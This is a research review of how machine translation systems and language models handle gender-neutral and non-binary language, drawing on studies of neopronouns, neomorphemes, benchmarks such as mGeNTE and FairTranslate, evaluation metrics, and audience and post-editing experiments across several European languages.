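Adding a neutral translation to the masculine and feminine ones gives non-binary people an option that doesn't misstate their gender. But a translation can be accurate about a person and still leave out information about them that is in the source.

English uses "their" for someone whose gender is unknown, as in "Somebody left their umbrella". It is also the pronoun used by Cal, a non-binary character in the Netflix series *Sex Education*, as in "Cal left their umbrella". A translator must avoid inventing a gender for the unknown owner in the first sentence, but must carry over what the second conveys about Cal's gender.

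Neutral wording works well for avoiding misgendering, but it can fail to show that a person is non-binary. A translator can avoid every pronoun for Cal by repeating the name or restructuring the sentence, but viewers may then never learn that Cal is non-binary, while the other characters are plainly "he" or "she". In the proceedings of the *4th Workshop on Gender-Inclusive Translation Technologies*, Daems, Van Hee and Van Muylem use Ártemis López's terms for the two approaches. Indirect non-binary language avoids gendered words, and direct non-binary language uses forms that make the identity visible. López warns that indirect language can obscure or erase non-binary identities.

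The rule that a translation should keep a stated gender supports this argument. If replacing "she" with "the person" is over-neutralisation, so is dropping a pronoun that identifies someone as non-binary.

Defenders of neutral wording can reply that it includes everyone and needs no new grammar. It also works when the translator doesn't know which new form a person prefers, and it reveals nothing about people who would rather keep their gender private. This reply is convincing for a memo to all staff, where no particular person's pronoun is at issue, but weaker for a novel or an interview in which the pronoun is part of how a person presents themselves.

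Translation software may not be able to tell from a single sentence who "they" refers to. In "The doctor said they were late", it could be a non-binary doctor, a doctor of unknown gender or a group of patients. However well the system handles the target language, it needs earlier sentences or information from the user to decide between them.

### The forms a translator can choose from

A neopronoun is a newly coined pronoun, such as English "xe". A neomorpheme is a new ending or symbol that replaces or accompanies a gendered ending, such as the Italian schwa or the German gender star. Translators into German, French or Italian often need neomorphemes, which English rarely requires.

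| Language | Pronouns | Nouns |
|---|---|---|
| English | they, xe, ey | rarely need a new form |
| German | dey, xier | Leser\*in, Lesx, Lesens ("reader") |
| French | iel, ul, al | enseignant.e, enseignant/e, enseignantE ("teacher") |
| Italian | often omitted | ragazzə, ragazz\* ("boy" or "girl") |

The German forms described in *Building Bridges* (Lardelli, Attanasio and Lauscher, 2024) work in different ways. The star in "der\*die Leser\*in" combines the masculine and feminine forms, "dix Lesx" replaces the gendered endings, and "dens Lesens" belongs to a complete new system that adds a fourth grammatical gender to German's three.

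The Italian schwa is easy to use when the masculine and feminine differ only in the last vowel, as in "ragazzo" and "ragazza". It is harder with "scrittore" and "scrittrice" ("writer"), because the new form has to be based on one of them, and "scrittorə" still looks masculine. Pronouns cause more trouble, because "lo" and "la" ("him" and "her") can become "lə", but "gli" and "le" ("to him" and "to her") have no shared stem. If "lə" replaces these too, the reader can no longer tell a direct object from an indirect one. The argument that neutral wording needs no new grammar is therefore strong in Italian, where, as Lardelli notes in the workshop proceedings, institutions and many academics resist the new endings.

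The lack of a standard also makes translation software difficult to test, since the software may produce a valid form that the test doesn't expect. Piergentili, Savoldi and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Gender-Inclusive Machine Translation with Neomorphemes and Large Language Models*, address this with Neo-GATE, an English–Italian test collection. Its reference translations have placeholders where gendered endings would go, and researchers fill them with the schwa, the asterisk or any other form they want to test. Neo-GATE uses these forms for people whose gender is unknown, so neomorphemes can refer to them as well as to non-binary people.

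### What commercial engines did with "hen"

*What about em?* (Lauscher, Nozza and colleagues, 2023) was the first test of neopronouns in commercial translation software, and it came before language models were widely used for translation. The researchers wrote 164 English sentences, half from WinoMT templates and half from simpler ones such as "Liam lost his phone". They varied the pronoun, using "he", "she", "they", "xe", "ey" and some rarer choices, including an emoji and the digit 0. Google Translate, Bing and DeepL translated the sentences into Danish, French, German and Italian, and the first two also translated them into Persian. Native speakers then judged the grammar, the meaning and the treatment of the pronoun.

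The engines handled "they" moderately well. When they translated it as an existing singular pronoun, that pronoun was neutral about 65% of the time, excluding Persian, which has no gendered pronouns. But only half of the Italian translations of sentences with "they" were grammatical. The engines copied "xe" and "ey" directly into the translation about 58% of the time. When they translated these pronouns instead, they used a gendered pronoun 56% of the time.

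The engines often copied a neopronoun without treating it as a pronoun. "Olivia found eir ring" became a German sentence about "einen Eir-Ring", as if "Eir" were a type of ring. Copying can still be correct, because the person may want the same pronoun in every language.

Lauscher and colleagues also tested translation in the other direction, from Danish into English. They used 48 sentences divided among "han" ("he"), "hun" ("she") and "hen", a recent gender-neutral pronoun. The engines turned "hen" into "he" in about 72% of cases and never into "they". This was a small test, judged by one English speaker, but the failure is striking because English already has an obvious equivalent in "they".

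### Language models can write the new forms

*Lost in translation?* (Link, 2025) compared translation engines with ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini on gender-fair German texts. The newer language models translated the gender-fair forms significantly more accurately into both Italian and English. But they mostly used neutral wording or named only men and women, and they struggled to include non-binary people even when prompted to.

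French results look much worse at first. *FairTranslate* (Jourdan, Chevalier and Favre, 2025) presents 2,418 English–French sentence pairs about 62 occupations. Each sentence has a masculine, a feminine and an inclusive French version, which uses forms such as "iel" and "diététicien.ne" ("dietitian"). The paper tests four open models with between 2 and 70 billion parameters. With an ordinary prompt, the models wrote an inclusive form in at most 5 of the 806 sentences that called for one. A prompt that told the model to be unbiased and LGBTQA+ friendly and listed some inclusive forms raised the count to 86 for the largest model and 2 for the weakest.

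These counts probably understate what the models could do. For each occupation, 5 of the 13 English sentences contain no clue to gender. The test pairs the same English sentence with a masculine, a feminine and an inclusive translation, and nothing in the English indicates which one will be counted as correct. If only the 496 sentences with a cue such as "their" are counted, the best model's success rate could be as high as 17% instead of 11%. The prompt also instructed the models to use the inclusive forms "only if explicitly requested", and "their" is arguably not an explicit request. Jourdan and colleagues had restricted the prompt because the models otherwise tended to make every sentence neutral, so the models could produce these forms but did not limit them to the sentences that called for them.

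Glitter, an English–German benchmark by Pranav, Hackenbuchner and colleagues (2025), uses passages of several sentences because a single sentence can't show whether a system keeps using the right forms for the same person. It provides reference translations in three kinds of gender-fair form: neutral rewording, the gender star and the "-ens" system. A translation that uses either neutral or visible forms can therefore be compared with a suitable reference.

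### A non-binary character in a novel

Lardelli also studied longer text, in passages from *Schwindel*, a German novel by Hengameh Yaghoobifarah. One of the main characters, Delia, uses the neopronoun "dey", with "demm" as the object form. Twelve translation students in Padua worked on Italian versions between November 2025 and March 2026, and Lardelli analysed the raw machine output they started from. The students used translation engines, mostly DeepL, for one passage and language models, mostly ChatGPT, for another.

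The engines often avoided the problem by accident, because Italian allows subject pronouns to be left out. About a third of the 192 words or phrases Lardelli checked were omitted pronouns. But the surrounding words still showed gender. In the opening sentence, the translations left out "dey" but described Delia as having been a "bambina" ("little girl"). Overall, 29.2% of the items marked Delia as feminine and 11.5% as masculine, and the gender could change from one sentence to the next. Some translations copied the pronoun as "Dey", capitalised like a name, and gave it a feminine verb form.

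The language models used inclusive wording more often. About 14% of their 225 items contained a schwa or an asterisk, and others used neutral phrases such as "persona che fuma" ("person who smokes"). Yet they gave Delia feminine forms in 32.9% of cases and never masculine ones. They did worst with object pronouns, using a feminine form for "demm" in 48 of 75 cases. ChatGPT also invented the words "ley" and "lem", apparently blends of Italian and German pronouns, and Gemini invented "fumator\*a" for a smoker, which has both an asterisk and a feminine ending.

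Lardelli attributes the feminine forms to the context. The passage describes a kiss between Delia and Ava, whose names are usually given to women, and the models apparently inferred that Delia was a woman too. This is plausible, but the German passage also contains "von ihr" ("from her"), which seems to refer to Delia. If so, the source itself contains a feminine cue.

The comparison between engines and language models is also uncertain. They translated different passages, and only the language models translated the love scene. Ten of the twelve engine translations came from DeepL, so those ten are closer to repeated output from one system than to independent results. Eleven of the twelve students asked the language model for inclusive language, but only one explained that the character uses a neopronoun. A prompt that stated Delia's pronouns and specified the Italian forms to use would have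 been a fairer test of what the models can do.

### Visible forms can disappear in translation

A source may already contain a visible form, such as the schwa in "lə lavoratorə" ("the worker"). In *Reasoning About Gender*, Di Natale, Schlutter and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models preserve such forms when translating from Italian into German. They compared DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before answering. They asked each model for non-binary translations of 272 sentences adapted from administrative and legal texts.

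Reasoning made non-binary translations much more common. V3 gave a non-binary translation of the word under test in about half the sentences, and the reasoning model, R1, did so in about three-quarters. When the source used a schwa, the rate was 43.3% for V3 and 83.3% for R1. When it used an asterisk, the rates were 70% and 90%.

However, "non-binary" in this test covers both neutral wording and visible forms. That is sensible for legal texts about workers in general, but it means the combined score doesn't show the difference that matters for somebody like Cal. R1 kept the asterisk in 70% of the sentences that had one, twice as often as V3. It used a visible German form for the Italian schwa in only 36% of cases. Most of its successful translations of the schwa were neutral, so the German no longer showed that the writer had deliberately included non-binary people.

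The models also copied conventions that work differently in the two languages. The Italian asterisk in "tutt\*" ("everyone") replaces a gendered ending, whereas the German star normally stands between the masculine part of a word and its feminine ending. R1 sometimes produced "All\*", which follows the Italian pattern and looks odd in German. Instructions or examples should correct such mistakes fairly easily, but keeping the whole sentence free of gender marking was harder. Even when the tested word was non-binary, another word in the sentence marked a gender in about one case in seven, and reasoning made no clear difference.

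### What non-binary people and audiences say

Better software won't settle which form to use, because the people concerned disagree, though they agree that the problem matters. Lauscher and colleagues describe a survey of queer people by Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues (2021), in which respondents saw more potential for harm to people who aren't cisgender in machine translation than in other language technologies. They considered pronouns particularly sensitive, since a system can translate a neutral pronoun as a gendered one.

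Lauscher and colleagues then asked people how software should handle their pronouns. They recruited through queer organisations and local groups in 2022, and their paper gives the number of participants as 44 in one place and 49 in another. The most popular choice was to translate a pronoun into one that expresses the same identity in the target language, but there was no consensus, and many participants favoured solutions that avoid gender.

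Participants translated singular "they" into German in different ways. For "Liam received a good grade, so they were happy", one German speaker repeated Liam's name, another left out the second subject, a third wrote "die Person" and a fourth used "dey". Some participants used "they" in English but gave only a gendered pronoun, such as "er" ("he"), for German. Translating their "they" as "dey" would be faithful to the English but give them the wrong German pronoun. A dictionary of equivalent pronouns therefore can't solve the problem. Lauscher and colleagues recommend letting users set their preferences where possible and avoiding gendered guesses elsewhere.

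Lauscher, Crowley and Hovy (2022), in *Welcome to the Modern World of Pronouns*, argue that developers of language software should treat pronouns as an open set that can grow, as the set of nouns does, instead of a short fixed list. Gromann, Lardelli and colleagues (2023) go further and call for participatory research, in which the communities that develop the new forms help to shape the translation systems. That would give developers better options to offer, although the participants can't choose pronouns for everyone else.

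Audience research examines whether other people accept the forms. Daems, Van Hee and Van Muylem studied how Dutch subtitles refer to Cal. In 29 of 36 places, Netflix's human translators used "die" or "hen", existing Dutch words that have become non-binary pronouns, or the possessive "hun". The translation engine ModernMT used the plural "ze" in 26 of the 36, which made Cal seem like several people.

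The researchers made three subtitled versions of a 90-second scene in which Cal's mother calls a radio show. One used "die", one "hen" and one the engine's plural "ze". They received 124 responses to an online survey in May 2025 and kept 77. When asked about the pronouns in general, participants rated both "die" and "hen" well above the plural. "Die" had the highest ratings, but its lead over "hen" was not statistically significant.

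The ratings of the subtitles were less conclusive. "Die" again scored highest, with 4.4 out of 5 for how well the words suited Cal, compared with 3.8 for "hen" and 3.6 for "ze". But this part of the analysis included only the 46 people who remembered the pronouns correctly, and the differences could be due to chance. Excluding people who hadn't noticed the pronoun may also have made the audience look more attentive than it is.

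Of the participants who saw "hen", 23 of 24 remembered it, compared with 13 of 19 for "die". This suggests a trade-off, because a form that stands out makes a character's identity harder to miss but may also feel less natural. Explanation seems to help, since readers in an earlier Dutch study of newspaper articles that the researchers cite found "hen" awkward as a subject unless the article said that the person was non-binary and used such pronouns.

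These results can't show what non-binary viewers want. The participants came from the researchers' professional and personal networks, and although 27 identified as queer, at most eight were neither men nor women. If non-binary people and the wider audience prefer different forms, a survey like this mostly measures what the wider audience prefers.

### The effort for human translators

When software gets a person's gender wrong, somebody has to correct the text, which is called post-editing. In *Faster, but not less demanding*, Lardelli (2025) asked twelve language professionals to translate or post-edit three English texts about non-binary people into German. They used neutral rewording for one text, inclusive characters such as the asterisk for another and a new gender system for the third. Post-editing was usually faster than translating from scratch, even though the machine output was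 biased, but participants found both demanding.

Lardelli's book *Gender-fair language in translation and post-editing* (2025) reports that new gender systems required more on-screen activity and felt like more effort than the other gender-fair approaches, and that participants used them less successfully. Participants preferred to combine neutral wording with inclusive characters. This is a practical reason to use neutral and visible forms together. A translator can use a visible form where it tells the reader who somebody is, and neutral wording where repeating that form would make the sentence hard to read.

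Correcting gender in machine translations takes a lot of work even without new grammatical forms. For *What the Harm?* (2024), 88 people post-edited machine translations to make the text refer to women or to men. The feminine versions took about twice as long on average and needed four times as many edits. The study didn't measure the work required for non-binary forms. But those forms usually require changes to the same articles, nouns and adjectives, and the editor also has to decide what the new endings should be.

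Some of this work could be automated. The redeveloped Fairslator is meant to prepare alternative versions that an editor can accept with one click. Where the translation uses new endings, this would be most useful if the editor could choose a system of endings once and apply it throughout the document.

Practice should also reduce the effort. In Lardelli and Gromann (2023), *Gender-Fair Post-Editing*, time and mental effort varied clearly between translators and between types of form. Sofie Decock's keynote at the 2026 workshop described an experiment with interpreters, who have to find the words while someone is speaking. Targeted training in non-binary language made them significantly more fluent and accurate, so at least some of the difficulty comes from unfamiliarity.

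## Do translation systems write neutrally when they should?

Translation systems almost never write neutrally on their own. Language models can do it when prompted to and shown how, but in the most detailed tests, which cover models from 2023 and 2024, they succeeded only part of the time.

### Testing for too little and too much

In the test collections GeNTE and mGeNTE, half of the sentences should be translated neutrally and half with gendered wording, so a system that neutralises everything gets half of them wrong. A system that always uses masculine forms should do even worse, because only a quarter of the sentences are about men.

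In *mGeNTE*, Savoldi, Cupin and colleagues (2025) found that the original speeches rarely identify somebody as a woman, so they changed some references to men into references to women until each language had 375 sentences about women and 375 about men. They also edited sentences that mention several people so that each sentence needs either only gendered or only neutral wording. This makes scoring simpler, but it excludes sentences like "The teacher thanked Mrs Rossi", where a translation should keep Mrs Rossi a woman and leave the teacher's gender unspecified.

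For translation into English, some of the same researchers built INES, a 2023 test set for inclusive translation from German.

### Why ordinary quality scores miss the problem

Scores such as BLEU, which measure overlap with a human translation (the reference), are poor measures of gender-neutral wording because the gendered words are a small part of the sentence.

One sentence in mGeNTE is a warning against discriminating against citizens who join private health schemes. The masculine Italian translation has 14 words, including "i cittadini" ("the citizens"). One professional translator replaced those two words with "le persone" ("the people"), while another used "coloro" ("those"). If the translation with "le persone" is the reference, the masculine translation and the one with "coloro" each share 12 words with it, so counting shared words doesn't distinguish the neutral translation from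 the masculine one.

More sophisticated scores have the same weakness. xCOMET uses a neural network to estimate quality on a scale from 0 to 1. The models that Savoldi and colleagues tested averaged 0.96 in German, 0.95 in Spanish and Italian, and 0.83 in Greek, even though they often used gendered forms where the reference was neutral.

A system with higher quality scores can be worse at neutral translation. In the 2024 study of GPT-4 by Savoldi and colleagues, Amazon Translate and DeepL scored about 31 BLEU points on ordinary translation into Italian and GPT-4 scored 25, but of the three, only GPT-4 could write neutrally when prompted.

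For French, Jourdan and colleagues found that all four of their models scored worst when the reference used inclusive forms. A low score can indicate a problem, but it doesn't show whether the model chose the wrong gender or a valid inclusive form that the reference didn't contain.

### How researchers decide whether a translation is neutral

Researchers therefore need a method that looks specifically at gender. GeNTE came with a classifier, a program that labels an Italian sentence as gendered or neutral. Savoldi and colleagues compared its labels with human judgements using the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of sentences labelled neutral that really are neutral) and recall (the share of neutral sentences that the classifier finds):

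F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The classifier's F1 for neutral sentences was 85% to 88% on translations GPT-4 produced with a suitable prompt, but 8% to 12% on the ordinary output of Amazon Translate, DeepL and GPT-4.

The figures are low because neutral translations were so rare in that output. If 6 of 200 translations are neutral, and a classifier finds all of them but also labels 54 gendered ones as neutral, its recall is 100% but its precision is only 10%, which gives an F1 of 18%. The actual classifier could still tell good systems from bad ones, and ranked them in almost the same order as the human judges did, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But it exaggerates how often a bad system writes neutrally.

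The classifier also works only for Italian and ignores meaning. If a system translates "I am happy" as "sono triste" ("I am sad"), the classifier counts the translation as a success because "triste" has the same form for men and women.

In *An LLM-as-a-judge Approach for Scalable Gender-Neutral Translation Evaluation*, Piergentili, Savoldi and colleagues (2025) tested five language models as judges of whether translations were gender-neutral, in several languages and with two kinds of prompt. One kind asked only for a verdict on the whole sentence. The other had the model first list and label every phrase about a person, which made all five models more accurate.

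For mGeNTE, Savoldi and colleagues adapted the more detailed prompt. The judge extracts the phrases about people, marks each as masculine, feminine or neutral, and checks whether a word in the English supports any gender it finds. A sentence counts as gendered if it contains even one gendered phrase. On 1,000 machine translations, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o matched human labels 92% of the time, ranging from 96% in Spanish to 89% in German and Greek. The open model Qwen 2.5 72B matched them 85% of the time.

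An accuracy of 92% is enough to reveal large differences but not small ones. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) also cautions that language models used as judges can favour their own output or that of related models, and that their verdicts can change with the wording of the prompt. mGeNTE avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, since GPT-4o comes from OpenAI and none of the tested models do.

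Some researchers check individual words against lists or dictionaries, which makes the results easier to trace but can't score translations that use none of the listed words. In *Fine-grained Gender Control in Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (2024), this left at least 20% of the samples in each test unscored.

### What three examples did for GPT-4

The 2024 study by Savoldi and colleagues was the forerunner of the mGeNTE experiments. It used the GeNTE sentences that don't specify gender, and three of the researchers manually judged the same 200 translations from each system.

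When simply asked to translate, GPT-4 did no better than Amazon Translate or DeepL. Where there was something to neutralise, about 97% of the translations used only gendered forms, mostly masculine. The rest seem to have been neutral only by chance. For example, "we have addressed" can be translated into Italian as the masculine "ci siamo occupati", but the more literal "abbiamo affrontato" happens to show no gender.

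The researchers then gave GPT-4 a prompt with three examples. In one format, each example showed a gendered and a neutral translation of the same sentence. In two others, the examples spelled out the reasoning, starting from either the English words or a gendered Italian draft. With these prompts, between 65% and 70% of the translations were fully neutral and about 15% were partly neutral. The format made little difference. GPT-4 did about as well when the examples contained none of the words it had to neutralise in the test, so it was not just copying solutions from the examples.

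The jump from 3% to over 65% shows that GPT-4 could already write gender-neutral Italian and only needed to be prompted to do so. But the judges considered 20% to 30% of the neutral wordings borderline or not fully satisfactory. For "rapporteur", GPT-4 wrote "chi ha redatto la relazione" ("who wrote the report"), although a rapporteur presents a report and may not have written it. The study left out sentences that state a gender, so it couldn't show whether the same prompts would cause over-neutralisation.

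### Recognising the need without meeting it

mGeNTE fills that gap. Savoldi and colleagues tested five open models, all from 2024, after dropping five others because of poor translations or failure to follow the output format. Each prompt defined the task and included four examples, two gendered and two neutral. The model first had to label the English sentence as gendered or neutral and then translate it, so the researchers could measure separately whether it recognised the need for neutral wording and whether it produced any.

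The prompt also came in four versions, with guidelines on neutral language, a system prompt (general instructions that precede the conversation), both or neither. The table gives the F1 scores for recognition, averaged over these versions, and compares how well the models wrote neutral translations. Qwen's German score is calculated from its overall average.

| Model | German | Spanish | Italian | Greek | Writing neutrally |
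|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | about 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.88 | best overall |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.93 | next best in Spanish and Italian |
| Phi 4 14B | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.83 | next best in German and Greek |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.91 | behind the leaders |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.89 | behind the leaders |

All five models were good at recognising which sentences called for neutral wording and consistently kept stated genders, but they were much less reliable at translating neutrally. A model almost always wrote a gendered translation after labelling a sentence "gendered", but it often did so after labelling one "neutral" too. For many combinations of model and language, this happened with more than half of the sentences labelled "neutral". Only Qwen in Spanish and German, and Phi 4 in German, followed the "neutral" label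 fairly well.

The models that best recognised ambiguity did not necessarily translate most neutrally. Llama 3.3 had the highest recognition scores, but Qwen produced more neutral translations. Phi 4 ranked second at writing neutral Greek, even though it failed to recognise more than a quarter of the Greek test sentences that needed neutral wording.

Italian and Greek had the lowest success rates. The Greek result is unsurprising, since the models translated into Greek less well in general. The Italian result is harder to explain, because overall translation quality was as high in Italian as in Spanish. Savoldi and colleagues suggest that German may benefit from the progress of inclusive language in German-speaking countries, which would give models more examples to learn from.

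Fuller prompts helped, especially for the larger models. Results were best when the prompt included both the guidelines and the system prompt, and worst when it included neither. With neither, Llama 3.3 dropped to the level of the small models, while Qwen declined less. Two people using the same model can therefore get very different amounts of neutral wording if their prompts differ.

### Why the label doesn't control the translation

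To find out why Qwen recognised ambiguity but didn't always act on it, Savoldi and colleagues measured how much each part of the prompt contributed to its output. They calculated

contribution of input i = | eᵢ · ∂L/∂eᵢ |

Here eᵢ is the vector for one piece of the input, and L is the sum of the scores the model gave to the words it produced. The derivative ∂L/∂eᵢ shows how L would change if eᵢ changed slightly. The method, layer-wise relevance propagation, adjusts how these derivatives pass through the network so that they better reflect what the model uses. The researchers then counted how often each part of the prompt was among the ten largest contributors.

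The task definition contributed by far the most to Qwen's choice of label. The English sentence contributed little, though slightly more when it contained words like "he" or "her". Savoldi and colleagues conclude that the model was relying on a shortcut, choosing "gendered" when it found a gendered word and "neutral" otherwise.

That shortcut works well on mGeNTE, where every sentence needs only one treatment. It would fail on "The teacher thanked Mrs Rossi", because "Mrs" doesn't indicate the teacher's gender. The high recognition scores may therefore overstate how well these models would handle ordinary text.

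The guidelines and the neutral translations in the examples were the parts of the prompt that contributed most to the translation, which fits the finding that fuller prompts work better. The word "neutral", which the model had just written as its label, contributed about equally whether the translation turned out neutral or gendered, so the label evidently did not make the difference. These results come from one model and measure contributions to whole translations, although gender usually depends on only a few words. They do suggest that asking a model to identify ambiguity first is not enough, and that showing it good neutral translations is more useful.

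### What happens when the source becomes ambiguous

People don't normally give a translation app guidelines and worked examples. Dawkins, Nejadgholi and Lo (2025) tested what systems do without them in *Gender-Neutral Machine Translation Strategies in Practice*. They analysed translations from English into Spanish, Czech and Icelandic by 21 systems from the 2024 WMT, an annual machine translation competition. The systems included commercial translators, specialised translation models and general language models.

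The test is deliberately easier than GeNTE. It covers only adjectives in dialogue, such as "stubborn" in "You're stubborn", said to a man. Changing "you're" to "I'm" makes the gender unknown without changing the rest of the sentence. Neutral translations are usually easy to find. For "fit", a Spanish translator could write "fuerte" ("strong") or "en forma" ("in shape"), neither of which shows gender.

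Dawkins and colleagues compared the share of neutral translations in the two conditions:

ΔN = N(gender unknown) − N(gender known)

Subtracting is necessary because some languages have more neutral adjectives than others. Even when the gender was known, 39% of the Spanish adjectives were neutral on average, compared with 19% in Czech and Icelandic. A system that uses neutral adjectives regardless of the context has a high neutral share but a ΔN of zero.

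When "I" or "you" left the gender unknown, the share of neutral translations changed by no more than 3 percentage points (ΔN) for every system in every language. Most systems used more masculine forms. In Czech, for example, Llama 3 70B's masculine share rose from 45% to 77%. A few used more feminine forms, including the Czech system CUNI-MH, whose feminine share rose from 43% to 60%.

Singular "they" had more effect, perhaps because a writer who uses it has visibly avoided "he" and "she". Dawkins and colleagues identify a neutral response in 5 of the 46 combinations of system and language. Claude 3.5 in Icelandic responded most, with its neutral share rising from 22% to 40%. The share rose by 7 to 8 percentage points for Aya 23 in Icelandic and for CUNI-GA, Unbabel-Tower and an anonymous commercial system in Czech. No system responded clearly in Spanish.

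Even these results are weaker than they look. The test had only 176 adjectives with "they", so an increase of 7 or 8 points is about 13 or 14 words. Claude 3.5 and another system rose by nearly 6 points in Czech, so the cutoff for counting a change as a response is somewhat arbitrary. Claude's Icelandic increase came entirely from double endings such as "(ur)", which offer a masculine and a feminine form and which Dawkins and colleagues acknowledge are not fully neutral. Without them, its neutral share would have fallen slightly.

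The measure also covers only the adjective. In a sentence about "the pretty nurse", a Spanish system can describe the nurse as "fuerte" and still write "la enfermera", which adds a gender that the English didn't specify.

These systems were not asked for neutral wording, which is why their results are so much worse than GPT-4's with a suitable prompt. Dawkins and colleagues also tried some examples on ChatGPT and Claude 3.7, a model from early 2025. When simply asked to translate, the models used masculine forms. When asked to consider gender, they gave a masculine and a feminine version. They used neutral wording only after an explicit reminder that gender isn't binary. These individual examples don't show how often this happens.

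It is debatable whether a high ΔN should be the goal. A system could instead use neutral adjectives for everybody, which would protect people of unknown gender without the system having to detect ambiguity. This would conflict with the rule that a translation should keep a stated gender. But Dawkins and colleagues point out that if neutral wording is clumsier and systems use it only when they find no "he" or "she", non-binary people may regularly get worse translations.

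### Stereotypes change the gender but not the neutral share

The same sentences show how stereotyping interacts with neutral wording. In one part of the test, the speaker is an "I" of unknown gender, and an adverb such as "brusquely" or "gently" describes how they speak. The table shows the shares of masculine, feminine and neutral adjectives for the three systems that Dawkins and colleagues identify as strongly affected.

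| System and language | Adverb | Masculine | Feminine | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5, Czech | none | 64% | 18% | 17% |
| | stereotypically masculine | 78% | 6% | 16% |
| | stereotypically feminine | 48% | 35% | 17% |
| GPT-4, Icelandic | none | 29% | 48% | 23% |
| | stereotypically masculine | 47% | 32% | 21% |
| | stereotypically feminine | 24% | 54% | 22% |
| Commercial system, Spanish | none | 48% | 16% | 36% |
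| | stereotypically masculine | 51% | 12% | 36% |
| | stereotypically feminine | 28% | 36% | 36% |

The systems were much more likely to translate a gentle speaker as a woman, but the share of neutral translations changed by less than 5 percentage points on average across all systems. It changed more in some individual conditions. For example, Claude 3.5's neutral share in Icelandic fell from 32% to 25% with masculine adverbs.

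Dawkins and colleagues infer that systems choose an adjective first and then its gender. If the adjective has only one form, the translation is neutral, but if it has two, the stereotype can influence the ending. On this account, neutral wording is a side effect of which adjective the system chooses, so correcting a system's stereotypes would make its masculine and feminine choices fairer without making it write neutrally more often.

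A neutral form can still carry a stereotype. The researchers found that systems could translate "modest" as "humble" for a man and "covered" for a woman, and "thick" as "dumb" or "fat". If both translations have neutral endings, a test that checks only grammatical gender will miss the difference.

Stereotypes also affected sentences that did state a gender. In *WMT24 Test Suite*, Dawkins, Nejadgholi and Lo (2024) described characters with stereotyped adjectives and jobs and then referred to them as "he" or "she". In Spanish, GPT-4 gave 99% of the adjectives the right gender when the pronoun fitted the stereotype and 53% when it didn't. About half of the systems had this kind of trouble. Some also tended to treat two people in conversation as a man and a woman, and made more mistakes when they weren't.

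### Natural speech and newer models

The masculine default also appears in natural speech, not just in the artificial dialogue sentences. In *ConGA* (Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti, 2026), a linguist marked every person in a set of English sentences as masculine, feminine or ambiguous, then marked each Italian word that showed the person's gender. Numbered tags link each person to those words, so the method can track several people in one sentence, a case mGeNTE avoids.

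When the English was ambiguous and the Italian showed a gender, TowerInstruct-7B used masculine forms for 215 people (86%) and feminine forms for 35. mBART, an older translation model, used masculine forms for 221 (88%) and feminine forms for 29. TowerInstruct sometimes used both genders for the same person. In "you're still dry, you're just being nice", it translated "dry" as the feminine "asciutta" and "nice" as the masculine "bravo".

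Hundreds of mentions of people in the English had no gendered counterpart in the Italian, many of them because Italian often drops pronouns. A missing counterpart therefore isn't evidence that the models were avoiding gender, and ConGA is better at measuring which gender a system adds than at measuring deliberate neutral wording. Both models are also small and dated by 2026 standards.

Prompting seems to help in other languages too. Hackenbuchner, Gkovedarou and Daems (2025) tested translation systems and language models on translation from English into Greek, German, Spanish and Dutch. Masculine forms remained the default, with exceptions mainly in Dutch, but asking for alternatives produced more varied and more neutral translations in all four languages.

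There is little evidence on models from 2026. The Chinese–Portuguese test from the spring of that year suggests that their default has not changed, but nobody asked them for neutral wording. Newer models would probably do much better than Qwen 2.5 on mGeNTE with the same prompts, since GPT-4.1 succeeded at rewriting Italian, although rewriting an existing sentence is a different task from translating one. It is harder to predict whether they would also keep gendered wording where they should, because the models in the French test readily neutralised every sentence.

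## Does neutral wording reduce stereotyping for readers?

Readers are less likely to assume that a person is a man when a text uses neutral wording than when it uses a masculine form. In many experiments, though, they still think of men more often than women. It is less clear whether neutral wording weakens stereotypes about particular jobs, because most researchers have chosen jobs without strong stereotypes.

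Tests of translation software can't show whether neutral wording reduces stereotyping for readers, because they examine only the text. If researchers measure stereotyping by counting "he" and "she", a program that replaces both with "they" will always get a perfect score, even though readers may still picture the doctor as a man and the nurse as a woman.

### An index that rewards "they"

Cho, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring Gender Bias in Translation of Gender-neutral Pronouns*, proposed an index for translation from Korean into English. Their test sentences use Korean expressions that can refer to a man or a woman, such as the informal pronoun "kyay". For a set of such sentences, the score is

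P = √(share feminine × share masculine + share neutral)

The score is 1 if every translation is neutral, and 0 if every translation is masculine or every one is feminine. Four invented systems show how it works:

| Pronouns in the translations | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 70% "he", 20% "she", 10% "they" | √(0.2 × 0.7 + 0.1) = √0.24 | 0.49 |
| 50% "he", 50% "she" | √(0.5 × 0.5 + 0) = √0.25 | 0.5 |
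| 75% "he", 25% "they" | √(0 × 0.75 + 0.25) = √0.25 | 0.5 |
| 100% "they" | √(0 × 0 + 1) = √1 | 1 |

The index is based on the assumptions that a neutral translation is always best and that, among gendered translations, an even split is better than an uneven one. Both are reasonable when the source gives no gender. But the second and third systems get the same score, although one system's translations never mention a woman.

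An even split can also result entirely from stereotyping, because the index counts pronouns across all jobs together. If half the sentences are about doctors and half about nurses, a system that makes every doctor "he" and every nurse "she" scores 0.5, the same as a system that chooses at random.

Cho and colleagues warn that a higher feminine share may reflect social prejudice, and their own results contain an example. On 2,940 sentences about occupations, Google Translate scored 0.25 and Papago, a Korean service, scored 0.22. Google scored slightly better because it used feminine words in 6.9% of its translations, compared with 5% for Papago. But Google also stereotyped more. It tended to use feminine words for jobs such as hairdresser and fashion designer, while Papago often used feminine words for researchers and engineers and masculine words for people in cookery jobs.

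To compare systems overall, Cho and colleagues average the scores for seven overlapping sets of sentences, such as formal, informal, positive and negative ones. Google scored highest, at 0.30, followed by Papago at 0.25 and Kakao, another Korean service, at 0.12. Averaging doesn't solve the problem, because none of the sets separates typically male jobs from typically female ones.

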